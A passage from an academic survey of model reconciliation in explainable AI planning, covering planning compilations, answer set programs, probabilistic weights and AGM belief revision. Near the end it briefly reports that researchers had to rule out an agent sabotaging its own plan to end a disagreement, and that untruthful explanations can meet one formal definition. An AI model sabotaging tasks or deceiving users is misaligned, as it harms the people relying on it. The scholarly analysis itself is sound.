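In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) instead translated the whole problem into a planning task that an existing planner can solve, so any improvement in planners would also speed up explanation. Their translations assume that the two models differ only in their initial states.

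This assumption loses no generality, because we can rewrite a disagreement about actions as one about the initial state. In the Fetch example, we add a new fact, "moving needs a tucked arm", and give both models the same move action, which requires a tucked arm only if this fact is true. The fact starts out true in the agent's model and false in the human's, and no action changes it. Effects are handled the same way, so tucking the arm lowers the torso only if the fact "tucking lowers the torso" is true. The two models then have identical actions and differ in three initial facts. Correcting one of these facts corresponds to one change in the original models, so an explanation contains the same number of changes as before.

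One of the two translations uses Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts first and tries to leave a follower with no way to reach its goal. The task contains two copies of the human's initial state. The leader makes up to *k* corrections, each of which alters both copies, and then carries out the agent's plan on the first copy. The follower wins if that plan fails or if a shorter plan reaches the original goal on the second copy. If the follower can't win, the leader's corrections are a valid explanation.

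With *k* = 1 in the Fetch example, the leader might correct the fact that tucking lowers the torso. The follower then wins by picking up the block, moving and putting it down, which takes three steps compared with the agent's four. If the leader instead corrects the fact about the tucked arm, the follower must tuck before moving, so it needs four steps but is allowed only three.

The other translation uses fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, which has no opponent. An action can have several outcomes, and a solution must reach the goal whichever of them occurs. A series of nondeterministic steps follows the corrections and the agent's plan, and each step can turn out to be any action in the task. Together, the outcomes cover every shorter sequence of actions. The planner succeeds only if each of these sequences misses the goal or includes an action that can't be carried out.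 FOND planning is harder in theory than Stackelberg planning, but researchers have worked on it for longer and have better planners for it. Sreedharan and Bercher wanted to see whether that would make up for the added difficulty.

They tested both translations, the hitting-set method, and a breadth-first version of the model-space search on 100 problems, 25 from each of four domains, with a 30-minute limit per problem. The times below are averages over groups of five problems, excluding groups in which a method solved nothing.

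| Domain | Average size of smallest explanation | Stackelberg | Nondeterministic | Hitting sets | Model-space search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 2.8–3.6 | 25 solved, 1.5–6.6 s | 10 solved, 56–771 s | 25 solved, 1.4–3.4 s | 25 solved, 9.3–16 s |
| Truck deliveries | 1.4–2.4 | 25 solved, 4.1–19 s | 3 solved, 6.8 s | 25 solved, 5.3–455 s | 25 solved, 3.2–50 s |
| Rover | 1.0–2.0 | 25 solved, 0.9–30 s | None solved | 15 solved, 10–52 s | 25 solved, 2.1–19 s |
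| Air travel | 1.4–2.0 | 25 solved, 0.2–328 s | 5 solved, 0.2 s | 5 solved, 130 s | 25 solved, 5.3–50 s |

Even with better planners, the nondeterministic translation solved only 18 of the 100 problems. The Stackelberg translation solved all 100, but so did the search, the oldest and simplest method, which was also about six times as fast on the largest air-travel problems. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute this to the short explanations. The set-up also favoured the search because each human model differed from the agent's in only five facts, leaving at most 32 models to examine. In the 2021 tests, the search had failed on all 12 problems when many preconditions and effects were missing. The 2026 results therefore don't show how the Stackelberg translation would perform when explanations are long, which is when a replacement for the search would be most useful.

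The hitting-set method solved 70 problems and did worst on air travel, where tasks have between 3,498 and 12,512 actions. A likely reason is the number of formulas needed to forbid simultaneous actions, since 12,512 actions make about 78 million pairs at every step.

Both translations use forms of planning that are probably harder than the problem itself. Sreedharan and Bercher suggest instead translating the problem into logical formulas of the form "there is … for all …", which are exactly as hard to solve.

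### Is the smallest explanation the most useful one?

The smallest explanation can still be far too long for a person to absorb, as it was for the competition puzzle that needed 708 formulas. When it is short, there may be several of the same size. Chakraborti and colleagues' search picks at random among equally promising candidates, although one might make much more sense to a particular person than another.

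Counting also treats every correction as equally easy to accept. In the example above, {d} is smaller than {a, a → b}, but *d* might be an obscure technical fact, while *a* and a → b are things the human can see for herself. Chakraborti and colleagues and Vasileiou and colleagues both point out that their methods could minimise the total weight of the corrections instead of their number. If *d* has a weight of 3 and the other two formulas have a weight of 1 each, the method would choose the longer explanation. Someone would still have to set the weights, which would probably differ from person to person.

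Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out by comparing the agent to a doctor, who tells patients less than she tells other doctors. The comparison supports selective explanations, but a doctor chooses what to omit by considering what the patient needs to know, which a count of corrections doesn't measure. Vasileiou and colleagues report that in experiments by Chakraborti and colleagues, people who were shown plans on maps understood explanations based on differences between models and thought them necessary. These results support the general approach, but they don't show whether the shortest such explanation is the best one.

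The 2021 article by Sreedharan and colleagues distinguishes "why this plan?" from the narrower question "why not that other plan?". To answer the narrower question, the agent only has to correct the human's model enough that its own plan works there and costs less than the alternative the human named. It can check a candidate explanation by running those two plans in the corrected model, without ruling out every other plan. The article concentrates on the first question because an answer to it covers every alternative. But someone with a single alternative in mind may then hear corrections that rule out plans they never considered. If the agent gives the narrower answer instead, they may come back with another alternative.

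Finally, an explanation is only smallest relative to the agent's estimate of what the human believes, because it leaves out everything already in that estimate. In the worked example, telling her *d* is enough only if she accepts d → c. If she doesn't, she still has no reason to believe *c*, whereas the longer message {d, d → c} would have worked either way. Besch and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect users of an assistive robot to spell out everything they believe, so their method doesn't use an explicit model of the user. But without such a model, a robot can't calculate which explanation is smallest.

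## Rules with exceptions and uncertain knowledge

In classical logic, adding a formula to a knowledge base never invalidates a conclusion. But people often drop conclusions when they learn something new. Someone who thinks a robot can use a door unless it is locked will assume the robot can get through, then drop that conclusion on hearing that the door is locked. The classical formula ¬locked → through doesn't capture this, because it lets them conclude that the robot can get through only after they have established that the door is unlocked. If they added ¬locked as an assumption, learning that the door is locked would contradict their knowledge base, and they would have to remove something.

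### Logic programs and answer sets

A logic program can state the exception directly:

through ← not locked
locked ← night

The first rule means that the robot can get through unless the door is locked, and the second means that the door is locked if it is night. The condition "not locked" holds whenever *locked* does not follow from the program. With only these two rules, *locked* does not follow, so *through* follows. If we add the fact *night*, *locked* follows and *through* no longer does.

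Gelfond and Lifschitz made this precise by defining answer sets. To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, we assume that exactly those statements are true. We delete every rule with a "not" condition that fails under this assumption, remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, and work out what follows. If the result is the set we started with, it is an answer set. The two rules above have one answer set, {through}, and adding *night* changes it to {night, locked}. *Origins of Answer-Set Programming* (Marek, 2011) describes how this definition grew into a general method for solving search problems. A programmer writes rules whose answer sets are the solutions, and fast software finds them.

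A program can also have several answer sets, or none. The rules a ← not b and b ← not a have two, {a} and {b}. The rule c ← not c has none, because it produces *c* only if *c* is absent. A program without an answer set counts as inconsistent, but adding the fact *c* to this one gives it the answer set {c}. In classical logic, adding a formula never restores consistency. *A New Approach for Revising Logic Programs* (2016) therefore considers adding rules as well as removing them when new information makes a program inconsistent.

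### Choosing additions and deletions together

Son, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Model Reconciliation in Logic Programs* (2021), carried the definition of an explanation over to such programs. KB_A and KB_H are now the agent's program and the human's, and the query *q* is a statement that belongs to at least one answer set of KB_A but to none of KB_H. An explanation is a pair (ε⁺, ε⁻), where ε⁺ contains rules from KB_A to add and ε⁻ contains rules from KB_H to delete, such that

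(KB_H \ ε⁻) ∪ ε⁺

has an answer set containing *q*. They also cover the opposite case, in which the human concludes *q* and the agent doesn't. The changed program must then have no answer set containing *q*.

Suppose that the door is locked at night only when nobody is on duty, and that tonight someone is. The human thinks that it is locked every night, and has no rule about when the robot can get through:

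KB_A = {night, staffed, locked ← night, not staffed, through ← not locked}

KB_H = {night, locked ← night}

The agent's program has the answer set {night, staffed, through}, and the human's program has {night, locked}. The table shows what happens as she makes four changes, one after another.

| Change to the human's program | Answer set afterwards | Does *through* follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Add through ← not locked | {night, locked} | No |
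| Delete locked ← night | {night, through} | Yes |
| Add locked ← night, not staffed | {night, locked} | No |
| Add staffed | {night, staffed, through} | Yes |

The third change adds a rule that is true in the agent's model, but once it is added, the conclusion that the agent was meant to explain no longer follows. An agent therefore can't choose its additions first and then delete whatever contradicts them. It has to check the program that results from the additions and deletions together.

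The first two changes are the smallest explanation, but they convince the human that the door is open only by leaving her without any rule about when it is locked. If she later learns the correct rule, she will withdraw the conclusion. The four-part explanation gives her the actual reason.

Son and colleagues give a method that always finds an explanation. In outline, the agent picks one of its answer sets that contains *q* and finds a minimal set of its own rules, ε⁺, that produces *q* there. It then deletes any of the human's rules that could produce a statement outside that answer set. In the example, this yields the first two changes.

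The method can delete too much. Suppose the human also knows that it is raining, and the agent's program contains nothing about rain. Rain is then outside the agent's answer set, so the method deletes the fact, although it has nothing to do with the door. This amounts to assuming that the agent is right and also knows everything relevant. Son and colleagues define explanations that delete no more than necessary, and others that add no more than necessary, but their algorithm isn't guaranteed to produce either kind.

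Requiring a claim to hold in only one answer set, like credulous entailment, suits planning but is weaker for matters of fact. If the human holds a ← not b and the agent adds b ← not a, her program has the answer sets {a} and {b}, so she has as much reason to reject *b* as to accept it. Son and colleagues measure this with an "assertive score", the share of answer sets that contain the claim, which is ½ here. They interpret the score as the probability that the human will believe the explanation, but this holds only if she finds every answer set equally likely.

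### Explaining plans with logic programs

For planning, *Conditional Updates of Answer Set Programming and Its Application in Explainable Planning* (Nguyen, Son and colleagues, 2020) adds the actions of the agent's plan to both programs as facts and uses the goal as the query. The dialogue system in *On Model Reconciliation* (Son and Ho) also uses answer set programming.

In the classical encoding, a human who didn't know that the generator could be switched off had to give up a frame axiom before she could accept the agent's plan. In a logic program, a statement is false unless a rule derives it, so no axiom is needed to keep "has run" false, and the human only has to add the missing rule, ranᵢ₊₁ ← offᵢ.

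### How this differs from updating a program

Researchers had long studied how to update logic programs. *A Brief History of Updates of Answer-Set Programs* (Leite and Slota, 2021) describes an update as bringing a program up to date when the world changes. An update starts with an old program and a given set of new rules, and the result must respect the new rules while keeping as much of the old program as possible. In reconciliation, the agent has to choose the new rules from its own program so that a particular query follows.

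Program updates and model reconciliation also treat old rules differently. In an example from *Updates in Answer Set Programming*, a person's television is on unless it is broken, and new rules imply that it is off while she is working on an assignment. The update rewrites the old rule so that the television is on unless it is broken or there is reason to conclude that it is off. In *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, newer rules instead override older ones, and the chosen answer sets reject as few rules as possible. Son and colleagues either keep each of the human's rules unchanged or delete it. They can replace "locked at night" with "locked at night unless staffed" only because the agent already has the second rule.

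*An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* comes closer to reconciliation because it also works with pairs, each consisting of a set of rules to add and a set to delete. In a talk two years after the paper, *Model Reconciliation & Its Applications in Explainable AI*, Son (2023) treated both abduction and program update as special cases of reconciliation. On this view, an update is the case in which the agent's program contains only the new information and that information is also the query.

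Reconciliation isn't meant to make the two programs equivalent, which would require them to have the same answer sets. After the two-part explanation above, for example, both parties conclude that the robot can get through, but the human still doesn't know that anyone is on duty.

Son and colleagues reported no experiments. Finding an answer set for these rules is NP-complete, as hard as finding a situation that satisfies a set of classical formulas. Their method avoids trying every pair of additions and deletions, but Son said in the 2023 talk that scalability was still an issue for the general algorithm. People may find rules with "unless" easier to read than frame axioms, but such rules make an explanation harder to check. If a set of classical formulas entails a claim, it does so whatever else the human believes, as long as her beliefs stay consistent. When rules have exceptions, she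 has to consider everything else she believes to know whether the conclusion follows.

### When the agent is unsure what the human believes

The methods so far give the agent a single fixed model of the human. An earlier planning method by Sreedharan and colleagues let the agent consider several possible models, but without probabilities. In their 2024 paper, Vasileiou and colleagues return to classical formulas and give each formula in KB_H a weight that increases with its certainty. They keep the agent's own knowledge base certain and again assume that it is true.

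The weights determine how likely each situation ω is:

P(ω) = (1/Z) · exp(sum of the weights of the formulas true in ω),

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a formula is the total probability of the situations in which it is true.

In an example from the paper, to which we can add a story, *a* means that a corridor is open, *b* that the robot can get through, and *c* that an alarm is on:

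KB_A = {a, ¬a ∨ b, c}, KB_H = {c with weight 2, ¬c ∨ ¬a with weight 2}, φ = b.

The human probably thinks that the alarm is on and that the corridor closes when the alarm is on. Her formulas don't contain *b*, so each probability below divides equally between situations where *b* is true and situations where it is false.

| Corridor | Alarm | Total weight | exp(weight) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
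| Open | On | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |
| Open | Off | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |
| Closed | On | 4 | 54.6 | 0.711 |
| Closed | Off | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |

The agent could tell her that the corridor is open and that an open corridor lets the robot through, so that ε⁺ = {a, ¬a ∨ b}. Given these, the probability of *b* rises from 0.5 to 1. But ε⁺ has a probability of only 0.096, because it conflicts with her beliefs about the alarm. The agent therefore also tells her that the rule ¬c ∨ ¬a is false, which makes that rule ε⁻. If the rule is false, the alarm is on and the corridor is open, and the probability of ε⁺ rises to 0.5.

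Explanatory gain adds up these two improvements:

G = log₂ [P(φ | ε⁺) / P(φ)] + log₂ [P(ε⁺ | ¬ε⁻) / P(ε⁺)].

Here it is log₂(1/0.5) + log₂(0.5/0.096), or 1 + 2.38 = 3.38. Explanatory power also takes into account how likely the formulas in the explanation are:

EP = G + λ · (P(ε⁺) + P(ε⁻)),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how much this matters. With λ = 0.5, the power is 3.38 + 0.5 × (0.096 + 0.904) = 3.88. (The paper prints 3.47 and 3.96 because it rounds 0.096 to 0.09.)

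The extra term makes sense for explanations that use a single knowledge base. Any two explanations that entail φ have the same gain, so the term gives a higher score to the one that is more likely to be true. In reconciliation, the measure behaves strangely because it can rise as the human becomes more confident in the belief she has to give up. Raising the weight of her rule about the alarm from 2 to 4 increases the explanatory power from 3.88 to 4.59. An explanation with a high score would change a lot if she accepted it, but she may be very unlikely to do so.

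It is also unclear whose uncertainty the probabilities describe. Vasileiou and colleagues define them as the agent's uncertainty about the human's model, but also justify them by arguing that people hold beliefs with varying confidence. A probability of 0.19 that the corridor is open could mean that the agent thinks the human might already believe it is open, or that the human herself considers it unlikely. The agent could ask her in the first case, but would need to give her evidence in the second.

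### What the probabilities cost

Computing the probability of a formula is a counting problem, which is probably harder than finding one situation that satisfies the formula. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore don't search for the explanation with the greatest power. Their method finds up to 200 of the most likely situations in which φ is true and keeps only the agent's formulas that hold in all of them. If those formulas entail φ, it searches them for an explanation using the earlier hitting-set method. Otherwise it tries again with fewer situations.

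The researchers compared the methods with and without probabilities on about 100 problems, with a limit of 500 seconds each. To make the human's model, they deleted a share of the agent's formulas and cut parts out of others, then gave the formulas random weights.

| Problems | 10% deleted, no probabilities | 10% deleted, probabilities | 50% deleted, no probabilities | 50% deleted, probabilities |
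|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25 solved, 67 s | 28 solved, 60 s | 22 solved, 84 s | 24 solved, 90 s |
| Scheduling | 33 solved, 51 s | 33 solved, 33 s | 30 solved, 34 s | 30 solved, 22 s |
| Random formulas | 27 solved, 30 s | 21 solved, 12 s | 24 solved, 3.8 s | 20 solved, 0.5 s |

The probabilistic method often did as well or better because it had fewer formulas to search, but it solved fewer of the random problems because finding the likely situations took too long. Because the tests used random weights and no human participants, they measure only speed, not whether the explanations fit what people believe.

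The weights are also hard to interpret. In the corridor example, both of the human's formulas have weight 2, but the rule has a probability of 0.90 and the alarm 0.81, because each formula's probability also depends on the other formulas. A person checking the agent's estimate of her beliefs could not tell from the weights how confident she is in each one.

### When both models are uncertain

In *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) allow the agent to be uncertain too. Both models are logic programs in which facts have probabilities and rules are certain. A party accepts a claim if the most likely scenario where the claim is true is more probable than the most likely one where it is false. The two parties disagree if only one accepts the claim, and the agent resolves the disagreement by changing only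 the human's program.

Suppose the ground is wet if it rained or the sprinkler ran, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.7. In the agent's most likely scenario with wet ground, both happened, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for dry ground. The human knows only about rain and gives it a probability of 0.3, so she expects dry ground. The agent can lead her to expect wet ground by raising her probability of rain to 0.7, which takes one change, or by telling her about the sprinkler and its effect, which takes two.

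To find out which changes people prefer, Tang and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations from a warehouse robot and asked which was clearer. From 100 people's answers, they estimated a penalty for each type of change: 0.87 for adding a fact, 0.98 for changing a probability, 1.02 for adding a rule and 1.15 for deleting one. The order is plausible, but the differences are small. These penalties imply that people would prefer an added fact to a deleted rule only about 57% of the time. The participants were also judging a robot's explanations of its decisions, not giving up rules they had relied on themselves.

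In the computational tests, search time and the size of the explanations depended heavily on which party accepted the claim. When the agent accepted it and the human didn't, the improved search handled programs with 1,000 facts and 500 rules in under 0.4 seconds, usually with a single change. When the human accepted it and the agent didn't, the exact search timed out on most programs of that size. An approximate version took between 1 and 19 seconds on average, and its explanations contained dozens of changes. The second case is harder because the agent has to undermine every reason the human has for accepting the claim, while in the first it only has to provide one good reason.

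## How an explanation changes the human's knowledge base: revision and update

When an explanation contradicts what the human believes, she has to give something up, and the definition of an explanation can leave open what. Suppose she believes that the porter has been round (*p*), and that if the porter has been round, the door is unlocked (p → u). The agent tells her that the door is locked:

KB_H = {p, p → u}, ε = {¬u}.

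She can accommodate this by giving up *p*, the rule, or both. Vasileiou and colleagues (2020) prefer γ, the set of formulas she discards, to be small, but they don't require it. Since their 2020 definition requires ε to entail φ by itself, she could discard everything else she believed and still satisfy it.

For planning tasks, they do suggest a way to choose which belief to drop. Only one situation in the agent's knowledge base fits its optimal plan, and their method treats every formula in the human's knowledge base that is false in that situation as an error. If the porter has been round according to the agent, the method removes the rule, and otherwise it removes *p*. But the human has heard only that the door is locked, which doesn't tell her which of her two beliefs the agent thinks is false.

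### Expansion, contraction and revision

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this kind of choice as belief revision since the 1970s. The dominant theory is AGM, published in 1985 and named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on K. Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences without removing anything. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough that p no longer follows, and adds nothing. Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to keep the result consistent.

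The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept that the door is locked, the human first stops believing that it is unlocked. She then has no belief about whether it is locked, so she can add the new belief without contradicting herself.

The choice arises in the contraction. A remainder is a subset of her beliefs that doesn't entail the unwanted claim, but would if she restored any belief she had removed. Applying this definition directly to the two formulas in KB_H gives the remainders {p} and {p → u}. She picks the remainders she considers best and keeps only the beliefs they share. If she prefers one of the two, she keeps all of it, but if she can't decide, she keeps neither formula because the remainders don't overlap.

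AGM doesn't specify which remainder is best. Gärdenfors proposed that she give up the beliefs that explain the least, which usually means keeping general laws and dropping particular facts. She would then keep her rule and conclude that the porter hasn't been round. This policy is sensible for a scientist, but it works against an agent whose explanation was meant to correct a mistaken rule.

### Does reconciliation follow the AGM postulates?

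Logical reconciliation usually adds all of ε and removes a minimal set γ of the human's formulas, so that she gives up nothing needlessly. AGM has six basic postulates for revision and two supplementary ones, and the last row of the table combines the two supplementary postulates.

| Postulate | What it requires | Does the usual rule satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | She believes everything that follows from her new beliefs | Only if we count the consequences of her formulas as beliefs |
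| Success | She believes the new information | Yes, because γ can't contain any of ε |
| Inclusion | She believes nothing beyond what follows from her old beliefs and the new information together | Yes |
| Vacuity | If the new information doesn't conflict with her beliefs, she gives nothing up | Yes |
| Consistency | Her new beliefs are consistent if the new information is | Yes |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent messages have the same effect | Yes, if she settles ties in the same way each time |
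| Superexpansion and subexpansion | Hearing *p* and *q* together has the same effect as hearing *p* and then adding *q*, unless *q* conflicts with what she believes after *p* | Only if she settles ties by a fixed ranking |

Ties occur whenever there are several minimal removals. If the human hears that the door is locked, she might give up *p*. If she also hears that it is raining, she might give up the rule instead, although the rain is irrelevant. Each removal is minimal, but the two choices together violate the last requirement. She can avoid this by ranking all the sets of formulas she might keep, with larger sets above their own subsets, and always keeping the highest-ranked set that is consistent with what she hears.

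The usual rule is also stricter than AGM in that it doesn't let a person suspend two beliefs when giving up either one would be enough. AGM allows this, and it can be reasonable when the person can't tell which of the two is wrong.

Vacuity holds only if γ is minimal relative to the explanation. The hitting-set method doesn't guarantee this, because it removes formulas that conflict with KB_A as a whole before it searches for ε. The human may therefore have to give up a belief that the explanation doesn't contradict.

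The 2024 version of the definition also departs from AGM because φ can affect what the human gives up. The human in the earlier example thinks the robot can move with its arm out. When the agent tells her that moving requires a tucked arm, she could restore consistency by dropping either belief. But φ, the agent's desired conclusion that the robot can't move, follows only if she drops the belief that it can, so the definition requires that removal. An AGM operator uses only her old beliefs and the new information, so its choice of what to remove can't depend on the conclusion the agent wants.

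### The same beliefs, held in different ways

K contains every consequence of a person's beliefs, whereas KB_H is a finite list, known as a belief base. It contains the beliefs she holds in their own right, and her other beliefs are derived from them.

Two knowledge bases can imply the same claims and still change differently when new information arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. The same claims follow from both men's beliefs. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

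An agent that asked Abe and Bob only what they believed about the party and Ms Smith would get identical answers, so it couldn't predict that the same explanation would affect them differently. It would also need to know which beliefs depend on which others. The estimates of KB_H in reconciliation contain this information only because someone chose to write the human's beliefs in one form rather than another.

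The choice between writing knowledge as one formula or several can be arbitrary, but it can affect what survives a revision. A lecture handout by Nebel, Wölfl and Hué compares revising {a, b} and {a ∧ b} with ¬a. Under the usual rule, the first base keeps *b* and the second loses it. In a planning model, an engineer could write "moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso" as one formula or two. If the human then learns that the robot can move with its arm out, she still believes the part about the torso only if the engineer wrote two formulas. As *Dynamics of Beliefs* explains, one version of the AGM postulates requires logically equivalent bases to give the same result. The usual rule does not meet this requirement.

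Belief bases have an advantage when the human's beliefs are already contradictory, as in the generator problem, where KB_H included a goal that the human thought unreachable. AGM revision still applies to such beliefs, because the consistency postulate makes no exception for them, although Vasileiou and colleagues claim that it can't be applied. But everything follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent belief set K, and an AGM operator would have to treat all inconsistent people alike, whatever they believed about generators. A belief base keeps the individual formulas, so a revision operator can choose among them. This is also why reconciliation can add the explanation first and remove the conflict afterwards, whereas the Levi identity has to remove first.

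### A mistaken belief or a changed world

Revision is for correcting or completing beliefs about a world that has not changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that a change in the world calls for a different operation, which they called update. Recording a pay rise in a database is an update, and so is recording what a robot has just done.

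Revision and update can give different results even when the new information doesn't contradict the knowledge base. In an example from Vasileiou and colleagues, the knowledge base states that exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and the new information is that *a* is true. For instance, *a* could mean that the east door of a storeroom is locked, and *b* that the west door is.

| Situation the human considers possible | If she revises by *a* | If she updates by *a* |
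|---|---|---|
| East locked, west unlocked | Stays possible | Stays as it is |
| East unlocked, west locked | She rules it out | Turns into east locked, west locked |
| Her conclusion | East locked, west unlocked | East locked, west unknown |

When she revises, she treats *a* as evidence of which situation she has been in all along. Only the first situation fits *a*, so the west door must be unlocked. When she updates, either situation could have been the true one before the change. Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* describes a procedure in which she finds, for each situation she considers possible, the most plausible way it could have changed to make *a* true, and then pools the results. Locking the east door doesn't unlock the west one, so both may now be locked.

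Katsuno and Mendelzon characterised update by eight postulates. As with revision, she believes the news afterwards, and logically equivalent formulas have the same effect. The result is consistent if her old beliefs and the news are each consistent, but update can't repair beliefs that were already inconsistent. If she already believed the news, nothing changes. This is much weaker than vacuity, under which she would keep all her beliefs whenever the news was compatible with them. In the storeroom example, she gives up the belief that exactly one door is locked, even though the news is compatible with it.

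The most distinctive postulate requires her to update each possibility separately:

(KB₁ ∨ KB₂) ⋄ A is equivalent to (KB₁ ⋄ A) ∨ (KB₂ ⋄ A),

where ⋄ stands for update. News about a change therefore can't help her decide which possibility was true beforehand.

The remaining three postulates concern related pieces of news. Updating by "A and B" must not lead her to any conclusion she couldn't reach by updating by A and then adding B. If updating by A leads her to believe B, and updating by B leads her to believe A, the two updates have the same result. And if her beliefs leave no question open, any situation she would consider possible both after updating by A and after updating by B must also be possible after updating by "A or B". Herzig and Rifi (1999) compared several update operations in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* and argued for rejecting two postulates from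 the full list.

### What the difference means for plans

Suppose that a robot has to get out of a storeroom. If the human learns that the east door was always locked, she can plan to send the robot straight to the west door. If she learns that the east door is locked now because something has changed, the west door may be locked too, so a safe plan has to include a key. When the robot heads west and explains that the east door is locked, its explanation is therefore enough for her to accept the plan if she revises her beliefs, but not if she updates them. The logical definition of an explanation is based on revision, since it has her keep every belief that the news doesn't contradict.

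She can infer more from "Someone has just locked the east door" than update captures. The east door must have been unlocked before, so the west door was the locked one, and now both are locked. Update misses this because its input describes only the present. Boutilier notes that update has to be modified if the results of actions are to provide information about the state of the world.

He also suggests splitting update into two steps. The agent first finds the most plausible event that would explain the news, then predicts what else that event would cause. In his example, a truck fails to arrive at a warehouse. If the most likely cause is snow on the route, the agent should expect other trucks on that route to be late too. Similarly, if a guard has locked the east door because the building is closing, the guard may lock the west door next.

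Encoding plans step by step complicates the choice between revision and update. In the simpler generator problem, the human doesn't know that the switch starts the generator. The explanation contradicts nothing she believes, so revision simply adds it, and she concludes that the agent used the switch. Vasileiou and colleagues show that update gives a different result. Before the explanation, she considers it possible that the generator started running although nobody used the switch. The explanation rules this out, and three equally small changes would make the situation consistent with it: somebody used the switch, the generator was running from the start, or it never ran. Update keeps all three possibilities, although the last two contradict her beliefs about the initial state and the goal. Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that update is unsuitable for explaining plans.

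Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that revision requires only that the truth of the statements stay fixed, even if the world changes. "The generator is running" can be true now and false later, but the truth of "the generator is running at moment 0" never changes. All the facts in the encoding are dated this way, so it makes no sense to use update, which suits undated facts because it changes them one by one as if the world had moved on.

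Revision can also handle news of a change if the facts are dated. The agent can say that the east door was unlocked at moment 0 and locked at moment 1, and the human can work out that the west door was locked at moment 0. Both doors are now locked unless someone has since unlocked the west one. Friedman and Halpern show that adding dates to the facts in an update problem satisfies nearly all the requirements of revision. The exception is the requirement for a single ranking of all possible histories by plausibility, because update never compares a history in which the east door was locked all along with one in which somebody locked it. A person who thought changes unlikely would find the first more plausible and conclude that the west door is unlocked.

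### Letting the hearer's own revision decide

Once the agent has found an explanation, a revision operator can describe what the human does with it. Vasileiou and colleagues argue that theories of belief change can't capture reconciliation, because a revision operator, like a program update, starts from given information, whereas in reconciliation the agent has to search for it. They add that an explanation may leave the two parties disagreeing about other things, but revision doesn't require two people to agree about everything either.

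Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, build their definition on this idea. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to oneself and others. In their account, α explains β to a person if, once she has revised her beliefs by α in her own way, she believes β and her beliefs are consistent. Write B_H for "the human believes", [α]_H for "after the human revises by α", and ⊥ for a contradiction. The condition is then

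[α]_H (B_H β ∧ ¬B_H ⊥).

Their example involves three housemates whose floor is wet because it rained overnight and there is a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept in a room without windows, so Mary tells him that it rained. Tom saw the rain but has been away, so she tells him about the hole. If Mary forgot that Bob knew about the hole, she would tell him both facts, which is more than he needs. If she confused Bob with Tom, she would tell him only about the hole, and he still wouldn't understand why the floor was wet.

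Bob believes that the floor is dry, so abduction, which only adds beliefs, can't explain the wet floor to him. Shvo and colleagues prove that any explanation abduction does find also counts as one under their definition of explanation, provided that the hearer revises her beliefs according to the AGM postulates. This follows from the vacuity postulate, under which she adds new information without giving up any beliefs if it doesn't conflict with them.

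If ε entails φ by itself, as the 2020 definition of Vasileiou and colleagues requires, every hearer who follows AGM will end up believing φ, whatever else she gives up, because she must accept ε. The 2024 definition allows shorter explanations, which don't have this guarantee. For example, a person who is sure that the robot can move, and is told only that moving requires a tucked arm, may decide that its arm must be tucked after all. The agent would have to add that the arm is out. Even for longer explanations, the guarantee depends on the success postulate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most controversial of the basic six, and other operators let the hearer reject ε.

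Shvo and colleagues also allow explanations that refer to beliefs. In the earlier collapsed-corridor example, the robot could therefore tell the commander that it believes the corridor is open, rather than stating that the corridor is open.

In this account, an explanation does not have to be truthful, meaning that the speaker believes it. Mary could explain the wet floor by telling Bob that Tom had poured water over it, and if Bob believed her, the story would meet the definition even if she did not believe it herself. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as one of several grounds for preferring an explanation. Reconciliation ensures truthfulness by drawing ε from KB_A.

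The definition is general because it assumes little about the hearer. Her beliefs could be formulas, a neural network or the contents of a brain, and she need not revise them according to AGM. But to use the definition, an agent needs a good estimate of how a particular person changes her mind, which is harder to obtain than a list of what she believes. One such estimate is that she removes a minimal set of beliefs, but whether people do this is an empirical question.

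The same three researchers applied their approach to plans in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (2022). In one example, Bob is about to fetch a medical kit from room A, but Alice, a robot or virtual assistant, believes it is in room B. Alice can tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A. An agent in this position can instead change the world to fit the other party's belief, here by putting the kit in room A, so that Bob's plan works without any explanation. Shvo and colleagues have to add constraints to exclude perverse solutions, such as an agent settling a disagreement about its own plan by sabotaging the plan so that both parties agree it doesn't work. In their model, Alice can tell Bob only what she believes, and Bob always believes her.

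## How people revise their beliefs when given an explanation

Most reconciliation methods predict that a person who accepts an explanation will give up as little as possible of what she believed before. Theories such as AGM recommend something similar as a standard of rationality. If people in fact give up more than they need to, that standard could still be right, but an agent that uses it to work out what its user now believes may get those beliefs wrong.

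Several psychologists doubt the prediction that people give up only the beliefs they must to restore consistency. They think someone who notices a contradiction mainly wants to know how it arose. The explanation she settles on then determines which beliefs she gives up, and these may be more than consistency requires.

### How people deal with contradictions

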